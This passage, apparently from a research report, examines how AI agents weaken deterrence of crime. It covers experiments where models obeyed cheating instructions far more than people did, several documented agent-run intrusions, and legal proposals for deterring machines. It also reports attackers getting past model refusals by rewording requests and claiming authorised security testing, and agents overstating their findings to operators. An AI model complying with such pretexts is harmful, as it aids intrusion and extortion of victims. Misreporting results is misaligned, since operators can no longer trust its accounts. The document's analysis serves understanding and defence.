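Köbis and colleagues predicted more cheating with the examples and the dial, because neither requires a person to spell out the lie. They did not expect honesty to drop from 95 to 75 per cent when people wrote explicit rules. Apparently, just having a machine make the report made some people more willing to cheat.

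The figure of 15 per cent needs some caution because the dial had seven positions and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest. Someone who left it in the middle counted as a partial cheat, even if they saw this as a compromise and not a lie. The pattern held when Köbis and colleagues changed the labels and when they analysed the reported numbers directly. People who used the dial or the examples were also more likely to ask for the maximum amount of cheating, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

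In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked people to, so the study provides no evidence that people are less ashamed to give a dishonest order to a machine.

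The larger difference was between how often human and AI agents obeyed. Köbis and colleagues passed the instructions to 975 people and four AI models. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 79 per cent. Human agents often refused and reported honestly, although they earned more if they complied. In a further experiment, participants could hide income from a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people complied with roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, and the models with roughly 60 to 95 per cent. An explicit prohibition at the end of the instruction made the models refuse more often.

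These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates may not hold for current ones. The stakes were a few cents, and the participants were ordinary Americans recruited online. The results are therefore of little use for predicting the behavior of an established fraud gang, whose members have already decided to steal. They are more informative about people on the edge of dishonesty, such as a business owner who tells an agent to raise revenue and doesn't ask how. If the agent then deceives customers, nobody ordered the deception, but the owner may have been content to leave that possibility open. Such cases blur the line between directed and undirected attacks.

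### Accomplices who refuse or talk

A person who needs help with a crime has to find someone willing, and the human agents in these experiments often refused. Suppose a scheme needs three people, each of whom would agree 40 per cent of the time. All three would agree in only 6.4 per cent of cases. Three AI agents that each comply 95 per cent of the time would all comply in 86 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because real criminals look for people they expect to agree, but that search takes time and exposes them to anyone who refuses.

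Accomplices remain a danger after the crime because they can boast, quarrel over money, or give evidence in return for a lighter sentence. If each of five accomplices has a 5 per cent chance of giving the group away, the chance that at least one does is about 23 per cent. That risk raises p, the chance of capture, for everyone involved, and it grows with the size of the group. An operator who replaces those five people with agents avoids that part of the risk, because the police can't offer an agent a deal and an agent doesn't boast to friends.

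Accomplices can restrain crime by raising doubts, but they can encourage it by supplying courage. Cusson suggests that young delinquents often offend in groups because they dare not act alone. An agent can also supply that courage, so an operator who wouldn't dare to act alone no longer needs companions.

Replacing accomplices with agents also has drawbacks for the operator. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. An agent's instructions are usually text on somebody's computer, whereas a spoken agreement between two burglars leaves no record. Agents also sometimes refuse, as some did during the Hugging Face intrusion.

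### Drones over prisons

Drones already let smugglers avoid one kind of physical risk. Someone who throws a package over a prison wall has to stand next to the wall, and a visitor who carries drugs inside has to pass a search. A drone pilot can avoid both and watch from a distance.

His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), which runs prisons in England and Wales, recorded 1,497 drone incidents in the year to March 2026, or about four a day (HMPPS, 2026). That was 13 per cent fewer than the 1,712 of the year before, when incidents had risen by 43 per cent, according to Unmanned Airspace's *UK Prison Services records 43 per cent annual increase in drone incidents*. The National Audit Office's *The costs of tackling drug harms in prisons* (2026) treated the earlier rise as one sign that the drug problem in prisons was getting worse.

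The HMPPS count includes any drone that staff see, whether it drops a package, crashes or seems to be taking photographs. It leaves out drones that staff only hear, and several drones seen together count as one incident. HMPPS warns that a rise in sightings may only reflect more careful reporting, and a fall could likewise reflect less careful reporting. Prisons found drugs on 26,630 occasions in the same year, up 1 per cent, but HMPPS doesn't publish how many of those drugs arrived by air. In the Ministry of Justice's *Prisons* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, a minister declined for security reasons to release data on what staff had recovered.

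The figures show that smugglers use drones regularly. They can't show that safety from arrest or injury brought new people into smuggling, because existing smugglers may have switched from throwing packages over the wall. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how many deliveries people attempted by each method, and who attempted them.

A drone also removes less human involvement than an agent does. Somebody has to load and steer it, and that person can lose their nerve halfway. Somebody inside has to collect the package. Police can still reach the people on the ground, and two counter-drone operations in 2025 led to nine arrests. Drone cases can therefore help test the effect of distance from the scene, but they are little help in judging what happens when the offender doesn't have to carry out the act at all.

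### What remains with the operator

An operator can still lose their nerve before launching an agent, but fear and doubt have fewer chances to stop the crime. Someone who plans 20 burglaries and has a 10 per cent chance of losing their nerve for good before each one will carry out about 8 on average. An operator who faces that 10 per cent chance only once, before launching an agent at 20 targets, will make an average of 18 attempts. With 10,000 targets, the averages would be about 9 for the person acting alone and 9,000 for the operator.

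The figures are invented and assume that the operator never reconsiders. Real operators may worry for weeks about being arrested, and they can switch the agent off. But that worry is closer to the calculated risk discussed in the previous section than to panic during a crime.

Delegation therefore leaves the operator's judgement of risk largely intact and removes most of the fear felt during the act. It also partly weakens conscience, by an amount that seems to depend on the form of the instruction. Three-quarters of Köbis's participants stayed honest when they had to write the rules, compared with about one in seven when they only had to turn a dial. An interface that makes operators state what they want done could restore some hesitation among people who would rather not know what they are asking for, but it would do little to stop someone willing to type the order.

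## How much crime do effort, tiredness and boredom prevent?

Some offenders who are not afraid still decide that a crime is too much trouble. Situational crime prevention relies on this when it makes crimes harder to commit, and even a small obstacle can work. Two of the clearest examples are a crash helmet law and a cheap electronic part in cars, though a determined thief could get past either.

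### Helmets and immobilisers

West Germany made helmets compulsory on powerful motorcycles in January 1976 and on slower ones in July 1978, but there was no penalty for ignoring the rule until on-the-spot fines began in August 1980. In *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989) used police records to track thefts per 1,000 registered motorcycles from 1972 to 1986. The rule made no difference to theft until the fines began. The theft rate then fell gradually, and by 1986 it was less than 40 per cent of its 1980 level.

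The helmet law was meant to reduce road deaths. It probably affected theft because people who take a motorcycle on impulse rarely have a helmet with them, and a bareheaded rider attracts attention once everyone else wears one. The law therefore made theft riskier as well as harder. Mayhew and colleagues expected it to have little effect on thieves who steal motorcycles to sell, since they could bring a helmet, and more on people who want a joyride or a way home late at night. The size of the fall in thefts suggested to them that most of them may have been of this casual kind.

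The study has no comparison country, so something else could have caused the fall. But all other forms of theft in West Germany rose by 21 per cent between 1980 and 1986, so a general decline in stealing is an unlikely explanation. Similar falls followed helmet laws elsewhere. Motorcycle thefts in London dropped by 24 per cent in the year after the law took effect in 1973, and Dutch surveys showed a drop after 1975. Natarajan and Clarke (1994), in *Role of Helmet Laws in Preventing Motorcycle Theft in Madras, India*, reported the same effect in a very different city.

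The evidence on car theft is stronger because the researchers could compare similar cars with and without engine immobilisers. An immobiliser cuts a car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition, so a thief can't start the engine by hot-wiring it. European Union law required one in every new car from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998.

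Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this sudden change as a natural experiment. They chose 24 car models that manufacturers sold both before and after fitting the device, and calculated theft rates by model, age and calendar year from 1995 to 2008. Models got the device in different years, which helped them separate its effect from the general trend in car theft and the car's age.

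The working paper version of *The engine immobiliser* (2016) reports that the device cut a car's risk of theft by 72 per cent. Some thieves turned to older cars, whose risk rose by 26 per cent, leaving a reported net fall of 46 per cent. Both falls are overstated because the paper treats the coefficients of a logarithmic model as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. The coefficient of −0.72 multiplies the risk by e^−0.72, or 0.49, a fall of 51 per cent. The net coefficient of −0.46 gives a fall of 37 per cent, close to the 40 per cent in the published version. The published version also calculates that averting one theft requires fitting 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in all. The working paper cites estimates of between €5,000 and €12,000 for what a stolen car costs society.

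The fall was about twice as large for the cheapest kinds of car as for the others. According to police investigators, those cars mostly attract joyriders and people who need a lift after a night out. Professional thieves instead stole keys from homes, showrooms and changing rooms, or took the car away on a truck. About ten years after the device appeared, some learned to reprogram a car's electronics, but this took preparation and technical knowledge that casual thieves didn't have.

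### Does the crime just move elsewhere?

Thieves in West Germany took about 100,000 fewer motorcycles in 1986 than in 1980, when police began fining people for riding without a helmet. There is little sign that they stole cars instead, although critics of situational prevention have long argued that a thief who meets an obstacle will steal something else. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000, roughly as much as in the seven years before the fines. Bicycle thefts rose in 1981 and 1982 but ended more than 50,000 below their 1980 level. Some of that fall may reflect fewer reports, because household insurance stopped covering bicycles around 1983.

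Crime does sometimes move to other targets or places. When British manufacturers fitted steering locks to new cars in 1971, thefts of older cars rose, and a successful campaign against robbery on the New York subway led to more robberies in the streets. Mayhew and colleagues expect displacement when another offence serves the same purpose without much more risk or effort. The inequality can express this if each alternative has its own costs and gains. Suppose a teenager would pay £15 for a ride home, and stealing a moped costs £5 in effort and risk, so the theft is worth £10. If needing a helmet adds £12, the theft is worth minus £2. The teenager will then steal a car only if that costs less than £15 in effort and risk. A teenager who can't drive will probably walk.

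*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures that allowed some check on whether crime moved. Of the 574 checks in these evaluations, 26 per cent found displacement. In 27 per cent, crime also fell in places, at times or against targets that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. For example, burglars may avoid a whole estate because they don't know which streets have the new locks. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime, although Guerette and Bowers could measure this in only 13 studies.

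These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the studies were too weak for a confident answer. Only about 5 per cent of the studies looked for crime moving to another time, and 14 per cent of the checks looked for a switch to another kind of target. Studies of movement between places mostly searched nearby areas, so they would have missed a thief who drove to another town. The true rate of displacement could therefore be higher than 26 per cent, but the evidence is good enough to reject the view that prevention merely moves crime around.

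Human offenders have reasons not to try another target or method when they are stopped. They know the streets near their homes and the places they visit often, but elsewhere they are less sure which houses are empty. A thief who has learned to hot-wire cars needs time to learn another method. Sometimes the original target was only tempting because it was close and easy. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, 43 per cent said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

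### Why most people online never face a personal attacker

Distance protects people much less online, because an email costs the same to send across the street as to another continent, but time and labour still limit attackers. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) points out that there were about two billion internet users at the time, so even two million attackers would have had a thousand users each. Most users could not have had a persistent attacker of their own.

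Herley calls an attack scalable if attacking twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. Mass email is scalable, but researching somebody's life to guess their password is not, because the second target takes as long as the first. Most types of attack are similarly laborious, even though scalable attacks produce most of what people see in their inboxes.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Anyone who learns the name can open the account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that finding each name takes five minutes of labour at £12 an hour, or £1. A million names then cost £1 million. If one name in 10,000 opens an account and the average haul is £1,000, the attacker collects £100,000 and makes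 a net loss of £900,000.

The attacker would do better to research only the people likely to be profitable, but nobody can see in advance who they are. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. Herley shows that the attacker must then find a sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. A positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, despite decades of work on the test. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that an attacker who spends effort on each person must concentrate on people of unusually high value, and that this value must be visible.

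Thieves who get into a bank account must also get the money out. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need money mules, people who receive stolen money and forward it by a method that banks can't reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before transfers start to bounce. Herley concludes that the shortage of mules limits this kind of theft more than the difficulty of stealing passwords does.

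The argument covers only attackers who want money, not a vengeful former partner or a government's spies. It is also an economic model rather than a study of criminals' accounts. Most people ignore security advice and come to no harm, which supports the argument, but spam filters and banks' checks must also prevent some of the harm.

### Why scammers write implausible emails

The labour involved may also explain why the Nigerian advance-fee scam uses a story so well known that most recipients laugh at it. In this scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for money to release it. A more believable story would attract more replies, but Herley (2012) argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that the scammer doesn't want them. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long conversation, which wastes the scammer's time if the person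 becomes suspicious halfway through.

In Herley's model, G is the net gain from a person who eventually pays, C is the cost of pursuing one who doesn't, and d is the proportion who would pay. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

If 1 per cent of people would pay, G has to be more than 99 times C.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each victim brings in £1,000 and each fruitless conversation costs £20 worth of time. The fraud is then profitable only if more than about 2 per cent of conversations end in payment.

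| | Believable email | Implausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2,000 | 100 |
| People who pay | 30 | 15 |
| Gain from them | £30,000 | £15,000 |
| Cost of the other conversations | £39,400 | £1,700 |
| Result | Loss of £9,400 | Profit of £13,300 |

In the model, the implausible email loses half the victims but nearly all the doubters, which could make it profitable. Scammers may not have reasoned this way, though. They could have copied letters that had worked before.

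Herley also suggests that defenders could deliberately waste attackers' effort. If 700 people with no intention of paying had answered the implausible email and kept the conversation going, they would have cost the scammer £14,000 and wiped out the profit. This defence depends on conversations being expensive for the scammer, which may no longer be true when an AI agent conducts them.

### The dull work behind cybercrime

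Criminals can avoid much of the labour of an attack by hiring a service, but somebody has to run that service. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, draws on eleven interviews with people who ran or maintained booter services, which knock a website or a rival gamer offline for a fee. The researchers also searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from forums and chat channels where people discuss and trade in cybercrime.

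They found that most of the work resembled an ordinary job in computer support. Booter staff rented and configured servers, moved them when a hosting company removed them, and answered complaints from customers who couldn't get the service to work. On criminal forums, moderators read vast numbers of posts and abuse reports, often unpaid or for around $20 a month. Few competent people were willing to manage servers for booters, and a service could quickly lose its reputation and customers when one left.

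Some people liked the routine at first because they could earn money while playing video games. Over time it wore them down, partly because other hackers had little respect for maintenance work. One former provider had lost all motivation after almost a year. Another person, who had controlled a network of hijacked devices, wrote in a chat channel, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it". According to *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a summary of the research on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, people are far more likely to leave cybercrime through burnout than through the justice system. Eleven interviews and a collection of posts can illustrate that pattern but can't show how large it is. A bored provider's departure also may not prevent attacks, because customers can move to a competitor.

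Collier and colleagues give two reasons why these groups had not automated the tedious work. Many lacked the technical skill. They also depended on legitimate hosting and payment companies that kept shutting them down, so somebody had to keep rebuilding the service. An agent with enough skill could solve the first problem but not the second.

### Forced labour in scam compounds

Romance and investment scams take even more labour for each victim. The scammer poses as a potential partner or friend, often for weeks, before asking for money or recommending a fake investment. Unlike the first email, these messages have to be written for each victim, so a gang that wants more victims has needed more people to write them.

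Criminal groups in South-East Asia have forced many of their workers to carry out online scams. The United Nations human rights office reported in 2023 that gangs might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia for this purpose. These estimates are rough because the gangs hide what they do, but even much lower numbers would suggest that willing workers were too few or too expensive.

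Captive workers can't quit when they feel bored or guilty, so force removes two restraints that affect other offenders. But the gang still has to house, feed and guard them, and anyone who escapes can describe the operation to the police. Agents that could hold these conversations would spare the gang those costs and that risk.

### Labour, the body and boredom

The inequality describes a single attempt, so the total profit from n attempts is n × (q·v − a − p·S). Labour raises a, the cost of each attempt, while physical limits mostly restrict n. A scammer who works ten hours a day and gives each victim 15 minutes a day can keep up 40 conversations, however profitable each one is. Tiredness tightens this limit, since people work more slowly and make more mistakes as the day goes on. Boredom can make an offender stop even when every further attempt would be profitable.

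| Limit | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Researching a target, talking to doubters, learning a new method, rebuilding a service | Raises a |
| The body | Travelling to the scene, needing a helmet, sleeping, getting tired | Restricts n, and can raise a and p |
| Boredom | Reading abuse reports, answering customers, watching servers | Makes people stop early |

The shortage of money mules only partly belongs in the table. Recruiting mules takes labour, but criminals need them because banks can reverse transfers, and they would still need them if recruitment took no labour.

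## What have attackers done with agents so far?

By the summer of 2025, some attackers had begun to give this work to agents. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims, possibly 17 or more in a single month, included healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent broke into networks, chose which data to take, read the victims' financial records to work out how much they could pay, and wrote ransom notes with demands of $75,000 to $500,000.

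That was a directed attack, as are all the cases below, unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, which nobody ordered.

### How agents and operators divide the work

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators picked the targets. Copies of Claude Code then mapped each target's systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tried stolen passwords on other machines. A person had to approve the first break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

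Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, they spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At the upper end of both ranges, one person could in principle supervise 24 such jobs at once. Anthropic based the 80 to 90 per cent figure on the pace and volume of requests, so it may understate the importance of brief human decisions such as choosing a target.

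The operators also had to check the agents' findings, because Claude often overstated them and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation, and notified victims and the authorities. The operators seem to have already passed some of their access to other teams, so the bans may not have ended the spying.

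Criminals were working in a similar way by 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several attackers the company suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group and alerted victims and the authorities.

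In these and the other cases it investigated, Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen data and decided how to make money from it. It also found that more autonomy did not always mean more damage, because a person had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it had agents, so we can't tell from these cases how many of the thefts would have happened without agents.

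The same division of work appears in an operation that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. Agents registered the web addresses, sent the phishing emails, watched for victims who fell for them, and rebuilt the malware whenever security products detected it. The operator intervened mostly to adjust the agents' instructions.

### Working around the clock

In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security firm NorForge, found about two dozen attackers who were running groups of AI agents with a free program called Cairn. They had left their copies open to anyone on the internet, which let him watch them work. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, follows the busiest attacker, a Chinese speaker who told agents in fewer than 100 Chinese characters to attack online shops in four countries. In about three weeks the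 agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100, typically after about 23 hours of probing.

The successful break-ins alone add up to about 2,300 hours of work, and one person working without sleep could have done only about 500 hours in those three weeks. This is strong evidence that tiredness no longer limits the number of attempts, n.

Fagerland estimated that the AI cost roughly $5,000, or about $4 per attempt. About one attempt in 12 succeeded, so the campaign pays if the average successful break-in is worth more than $50, ignoring the risk of punishment. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, a person would cost $690 for the 23 hours of one successful break-in, before counting the failures. Nobody knows what the break-ins were worth. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, and one victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the affected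 site held only product support information.

Some attackers don't pay for the AI they use. Companies that build software on an AI model access it with a secret key, and the provider bills the key's owner. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations entirely on stolen keys and, according to Anthropic, got into at least 14 of 42 targets. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stolen keys bring the cost of an attempt, *a*, close to zero, apart from the effort of stealing them.

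Agents also keep working while their owners are away. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran a program that searched for software weaknesses and collected intelligence unattended. Other accounts emphasize speed and volume. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) attributes those thefts to a group of agents working for a financially motivated attacker. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes another campaign, in which the attacker got into the administration panels of 429 websites. These figures are weaker evidence about fatigue than Fagerland's, because ordinary scripts could already attack many sites quickly.

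### How much skill an attacker still needs

One attacker carelessly left an unusually full record of what a novice can do with agents. He had broken into a server and copied Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, onto it. The owner noticed, downloaded his files and gave them to malware analysts. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes the files, which contain more than 1,000 sessions, including the attacker's prompts and the agents' reasoning, and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

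The attacker did little of the technical work. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, he gave orders as vague as "recon this", and Claude looked for exposed services, identified weaknesses, wrote the code and collected the data. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name and education, and later confirmed his home internet address to it. The analysts concluded that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa. The agents gave him the skill to break in, which raised q, his chance of success, but they did not keep him from making mistakes that raised p, his chance of being caught.

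Other leaked logs suggest that skill still matters a lot. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, collected files that many attackers had left behind. Novices could build tools that technically worked but struggled to improve or repair them. One novice, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, had an AI model write software for flooding websites with traffic, then had to prompt it repeatedly to fix the faults. Another had an agent try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. Skilled operators got much more out of the same kind of model. One of their frameworks could carry out an intrusion unattended, from the first search to lasting access.

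The largest set of cases comes from Anthropic's records. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's activity to a public catalogue of attack techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The small gap suggests that AI now supplies much of the range of techniques that once took years to learn, though the counts don't show whether the techniques worked.

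Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the attacker posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The score measures how worrying an account was and doesn't predict the attacker's success. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The choice of accounts could also matter, because the study included only those with enough detail to classify.

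Most of these attackers were still using AI to prepare for attacks. About two-thirds used it to write malware, but only 54 of the 832, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move between machines inside a network they had entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56, against 47 for the whole group. The 2025 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100, although it used no more techniques than many medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators had linked the steps so that the agents could carry them out in sequence.

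### Refusals and second thoughts

A human accomplice can stop a crime by refusing, but the agents in these cases seldom refused for long. In the more than 1,000 sessions that OALABS Research recovered, Claude blocked nine requests and Codex one. Most blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data. He usually got past them by rewording the request and insisting that a client had authorised the work as a security test. Claude eventually wrote a file titled "Goldmine" that ranked the companies by how much ransom they might pay.

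The spies of 2025 had used the same cover story, claiming to work for legitimate security firms, and had split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Talos found that claiming permission was usually enough to get a model's help. When one attacker was repeatedly refused, he switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work. The models in the recovered sessions were already at least a generation old, so the number of refusals is weak evidence of how the newest ones would respond.

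The logs are less useful for studying the operators' hesitation, because they record instructions, and people who lost their nerve before giving any left no sessions to study. Fagerland's hacker launched more than 1,200 attacks with one short text, which left few chances to reconsider, though the hacker might have felt no hesitation anyway.

### A trial of AI in romance scams

Scams that depend on long conversations allow a more direct comparison with human workers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds, most of them trafficked into the job. In one division of about 300 people, 87 per cent did the early work of finding victims and winning their trust. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages and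 draft replies.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could build trust on its own. For a week, 22 volunteers texted two partners they believed were human. One was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an agent. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46 per cent of volunteers (about ten people) to install it, and the human persuaded 18 per cent (about four). The volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the agent, and some praised it as a good listener.

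The trial was small, and another ten people dropped out before the end. Unlike real targets, the volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, and nobody asked them for money. The two partners recommended different apps, so the apps could explain part of the gap. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that professional scammers would probably have done better than the university staff. The result is reasonable evidence that an agent can hold a friendly conversation with a person for a week without losing their trust, but it can't show how much money an agent would steal.

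Agents had not replaced the trafficked workers in scam compounds. Insiders said that trafficked labour still cost less than paying for an AI model, so the gangs had little financial reason to free their captives. Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as AI gets cheaper and police raids make compounds harder to run. They had heard of gangs automating the first contact with victims, but not of any automating the whole scam. Senior staff still persuaded victims to invest, because a mistake at that stage could waste weeks of work.

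### Which attacks come to light

Most of this evidence exists because a provider noticed attacks by its own customers or because attackers were careless. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) describes another careless attacker, whom the security firm CrowdStrike linked to break-ins at South Korean banks after finding folders of agent session histories open on the internet. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer and secures the files would avoid both kinds of detection. Careful attackers are therefore probably underrepresented, and the low skill of many known attackers may partly reflect how researchers found them.

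Most sources also leave out failed attacks. In those that do count targets, the spies succeeded against a handful of about 30, the activist against 14 of 42, and Fagerland's hacker against about one in 12. These rates are not comparable, because a government agency is harder to enter than a small shop and each source used its own definition of a target.

Anthropic sells its models for defence, among other uses, and security firms sell protection, so both have reasons to publicise alarming cases. Model providers also have a reason to leave out cases that make their safeguards look weak. Agents' claims of success need checking too, as the fabricated findings of 2025 showed. The October 2026 break-ins are better supported than most cases, because Reuters independently identified the victims and several of them confirmed an intrusion. Together, the cases are good evidence that one person can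 now run many attacks cheaply, but they are a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

### Turning access into money

Agents have made breaking in much easier, but attackers still have to turn what they take into money. The man with 14 victims had a ranked list of likely ransoms, yet the recovered logs contain no sign that he collected one. The records of the South Korean bank attacker showed no specific plan for making money. Anthropic's 2026 report takes a similar view, that autonomy cuts the attacker's costs, a, and leaves the possible gains, v, largely unchanged.

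The shortage of money mules that Herley described still matters to thieves who transfer money out of bank accounts. It matters less to attackers who demand ransoms in cryptocurrency or sell stolen records, as some ShinyHunters affiliates did. These attackers need buyers or paying victims instead, and must contact them. That contact may be the most exposed part of the crime for an operator who stayed away from the break-in.

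## Can the agent itself be deterred?

An agent can't go to prison, lose a job or feel shame, but it responds to text, which may mention auditors, penalties or the agent's own shutdown. If reading such text leads an agent to break fewer rules, some form of deterrence could work on the agent as well as on its operator. Legal scholars discussed this possibility before there was much data, and researchers have since begun to test it.

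### A machine that treats a penalty as a cost

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *'Hard AI Crime'* that the law could deter machines. They imagine a trading agent whose only goal is profit and which learns on its own that spoofing, placing large orders and cancelling them before they go through to mislead other traders, is profitable. The people who built and deployed the agent neither intended this nor could reasonably have foreseen it, so none of them has the guilty mind that criminal law requires. Convicting the agent would make little sense either, because it can't respond to moral reasons. Nerantzi and Sartor focus on preventing such cases, whereas other lawyers focus on who is to blame, and they propose a separate set of penalties for machines that does not depend on blame.

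Nerantzi and Sartor build their proposal on Becker's theory of deterrence. Critics of that theory object that real people calculate badly, and that the state wrongs people if it punishes them merely to deter others. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that neither objection applies to a machine that is built to maximise a goal and has no moral rights. Such a machine would weigh a penalty along with an action's other consequences and choose the action with the best expected result.

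In their example, honest trading brings the agent 2 units of value. Manipulation brings 10 if undetected and 8 if detected, because detection harms the agent's reputation. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, manipulation has an expected value of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6, so the agent manipulates. With a penalty of 100 for detected manipulation, the expected value falls to 0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4, so the agent trades honestly.

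The result depends heavily on the chance of detection. At 20 per cent, any penalty above 38 would be enough to deter manipulation. At 5 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 158, and a penalty of 100 would leave manipulation worth 4.9, more than honest trading. Nerantzi and Sartor nevertheless oppose extreme penalties, because the authorities might penalise the wrong machine and because breaking a rule might be justified in an emergency.

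Passing a law doesn't change a program, so the main difficulty is getting the penalty into the machine's calculations. Nerantzi and Sartor would make deployers responsible for this, by adding expected penalties to the agent's goals, programming legal rules as absolute limits, or both. But a deployer who adds a penalty is designing the agent, not threatening it, and could just as easily leave the penalty out, so the threat that matters is the one against the deployer. In a Max Planck Institute project on a similar "AI deterrence formula", too, only people could be punished, either for failing to build in such a mechanism or for delegating carelessly.

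Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledged in 2024 that machines of this kind were still rare and mostly found in laboratories. Attackers today use agents built on language models, which don't normally contain an explicit list of costs and gains where a deployer could enter a fine. A penalty can influence these agents only through their instructions or training.

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) considers whether a court should punish the AI itself. It begins with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online marketplace for an art project. In 2015 the program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the Swiss police seized it along with its purchases. They later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

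Abbott and Sarch ask whether punishing AI would do any good, whether it would respect basic principles such as not punishing beyond guilt, and whether something else would work as well with fewer drawbacks. They think a coherent case for it is possible, partly because courts already convict corporations, but they conclude that it isn't justified. It would require some form of legal personhood for AI, which might gradually bring rights with it, and a new account of what counts as a guilty mind in a program. Modest changes to the criminal law for people, and wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits.

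They also think that current AI would probably not respond to punishment. Destroying a program could still deter its developers, owners and users, because they would lose money. They disagree with Nerantzi and Sartor about the law, but under both proposals the credible threat is to people.

### Does it help to say that an auditor is watching?

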